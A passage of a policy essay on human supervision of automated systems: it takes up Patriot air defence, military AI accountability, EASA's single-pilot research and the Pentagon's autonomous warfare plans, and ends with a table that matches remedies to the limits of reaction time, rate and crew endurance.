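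Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention only within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. In 2003, those conditions had been set for a different kind of war. The main weakness of every preset limit is that it may not suit the situation in which it is used, and people may discover this only after the weapon has fired.

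Patriot had operators, so it does not clearly show what happens without supervisors. It is at least as good an argument against relying on supervisors who are trained to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. Better training alone would not have fixed the identification system, and more control helps only when operators have time to use it.

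### Accountability, repeated errors and escalation

A named commander who has signed the rules can be held accountable for what an autonomous weapon does, although critics often say that nobody will be. Holding that commander responsible may be fairer than blaming an operator who had 20 seconds to decide. But Devitt argues that commanders are not fully responsible if somebody gave them only part of the relevant information. A signature therefore does little to establish responsibility if the manufacturer or the commander's own staff concealed what the machine does badly.

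Errors are harder to deal with when every copy of a system repeats them. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and only 30% in snow. Snow would make every copy of the software less accurate at once, whereas a team of analysts would probably make different mistakes and might notice one another's.

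Without review, errors also build up quickly. If the invented post's agents take 180 risky actions an hour and a new fault spoils one in 20, they will take 216 bad actions in 24 hours. If they have to stop for a check after every 50 actions, the first check should come after two or three bad ones.

Escalation is the most speculative of these objections, but it could have the worst outcome. An automatic defence might mistake a foreign patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's defences might respond before either government knew what had happened. A rule against firing across a border would reduce this risk, but a rule written in advance cannot account for new circumstances, such as peace talks that began the same day.

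Summers writes that in British targeting practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike can still split a coalition, or lead a local community to stop cooperating with an army that relies on it for information. No fixed rule settles the policy adviser's question, so people should decide it whenever there is time. The Cipher Brief, though sympathetic to autonomy, also recommends reserving human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions.

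### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed removing a person for a different reason, which is to let airlines use fewer pilots. On long flights, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. Cruise is usually quiet, so the proposal is a good test of whether an organisation can safely save labour when the tempo is low.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), commissioned by the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), drew on a large survey, industry interviews, reviews of earlier research and two simulator experiments. In the concept tested, one pilot was off the flight deck for 150 minutes at a time.

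The plan let one pilot rest while the other worked alone. The lone pilots had a comfortable workload, but they were bored, and this kind of work makes people drowsy. During the solo period, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot was a doubtful backup. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. In the experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire as well as usual soon after the second pilot woke, but few people took part. Many pilots found it hard to follow a rule that kept a newly woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed time, and some thought no captain would wait during an emergency. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, people could typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake and put on an oxygen mask in that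 time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. One participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect subtle incapacitation as well as a person.

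The researchers concluded that nobody can currently show that having one pilot at the controls is as safe as having two. EASA reached the same conclusion and wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). Manufacturers did not share details of the systems they are planning, so the research does not prove that one pilot could never be safe enough.

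EASA was right to require the people who want to remove a pilot to show that something else does the pilot's job equally well. A company could apply the same test before it leaves one supervisor alone at night, and it should not count a colleague asleep in the next room as cover for alerts that need a response within half an hour.

### Pressure to remove supervisors

Military suppliers and their customers have no such referee. In early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its AI model Claude to spy on Americans or in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon refused and designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision, arguing among other things that it violated the company's right to free speech. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major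 Role in the War on Iran* that by May the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

A supplier's conditions, such as Anthropic's, are a weak safeguard if the customer can find another supplier. The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons but does not ban them. It also requires testing, and the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of that testing. Testing matters more as supervision shrinks, because it may be the last time a person looks closely at what the weapon does.

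The Pentagon also plans to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the command's start date. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

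The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly, deliver "persistent combat power" and win "the cost exchange". Those are reasonable military aims, but they strain supervision. Persistence means longer operations, larger numbers mean more decisions, and staffing crews so that they can sleep properly costs money. The mission statement does not mention supervisors, but the memo calls for guidance to the armed services on careers in robotics, which Vincent reports was due by December 4. That guidance would be a good place to settle, before the drones arrive, how many people each system needs and when they rest, so that the Predator squadrons' shortage of crews is not repeated.

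### Matching the remedy to the limit

The invented post has a rate problem, so it doesn't need to give up supervision. On the first night, the company should hold the agents to 70 alerts an hour, or slightly fewer to leave room for probes. Over the next few days, it can merge duplicate alerts and give standing permission for actions that are easy to undo. It should let the agents speed up only as far as the probes show that the sorting works.

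A post that runs into a different limit needs a different answer:

| Limit | Defensible options | What does not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction: one event leaves too little time | Slow the system where possible. Otherwise let it act within tested limits on target, area, duration and scale, with a supervisor who can shut it down | Adding people, or asking for approvals that nobody has time to consider |
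| Rate: too many events arrive | Cap the actions, merge duplicates, sort by possible harm and test the sorting, give standing permission for reversible actions, or add people | Faster approvals, or hiding alerts while the system carries on |
| Duration: the crew wears out | Relieve the crew, add staff, or slow or stop the system until rested people arrive | Giving the system more freedom because the crew is tired, or leaving one person to cover alone |
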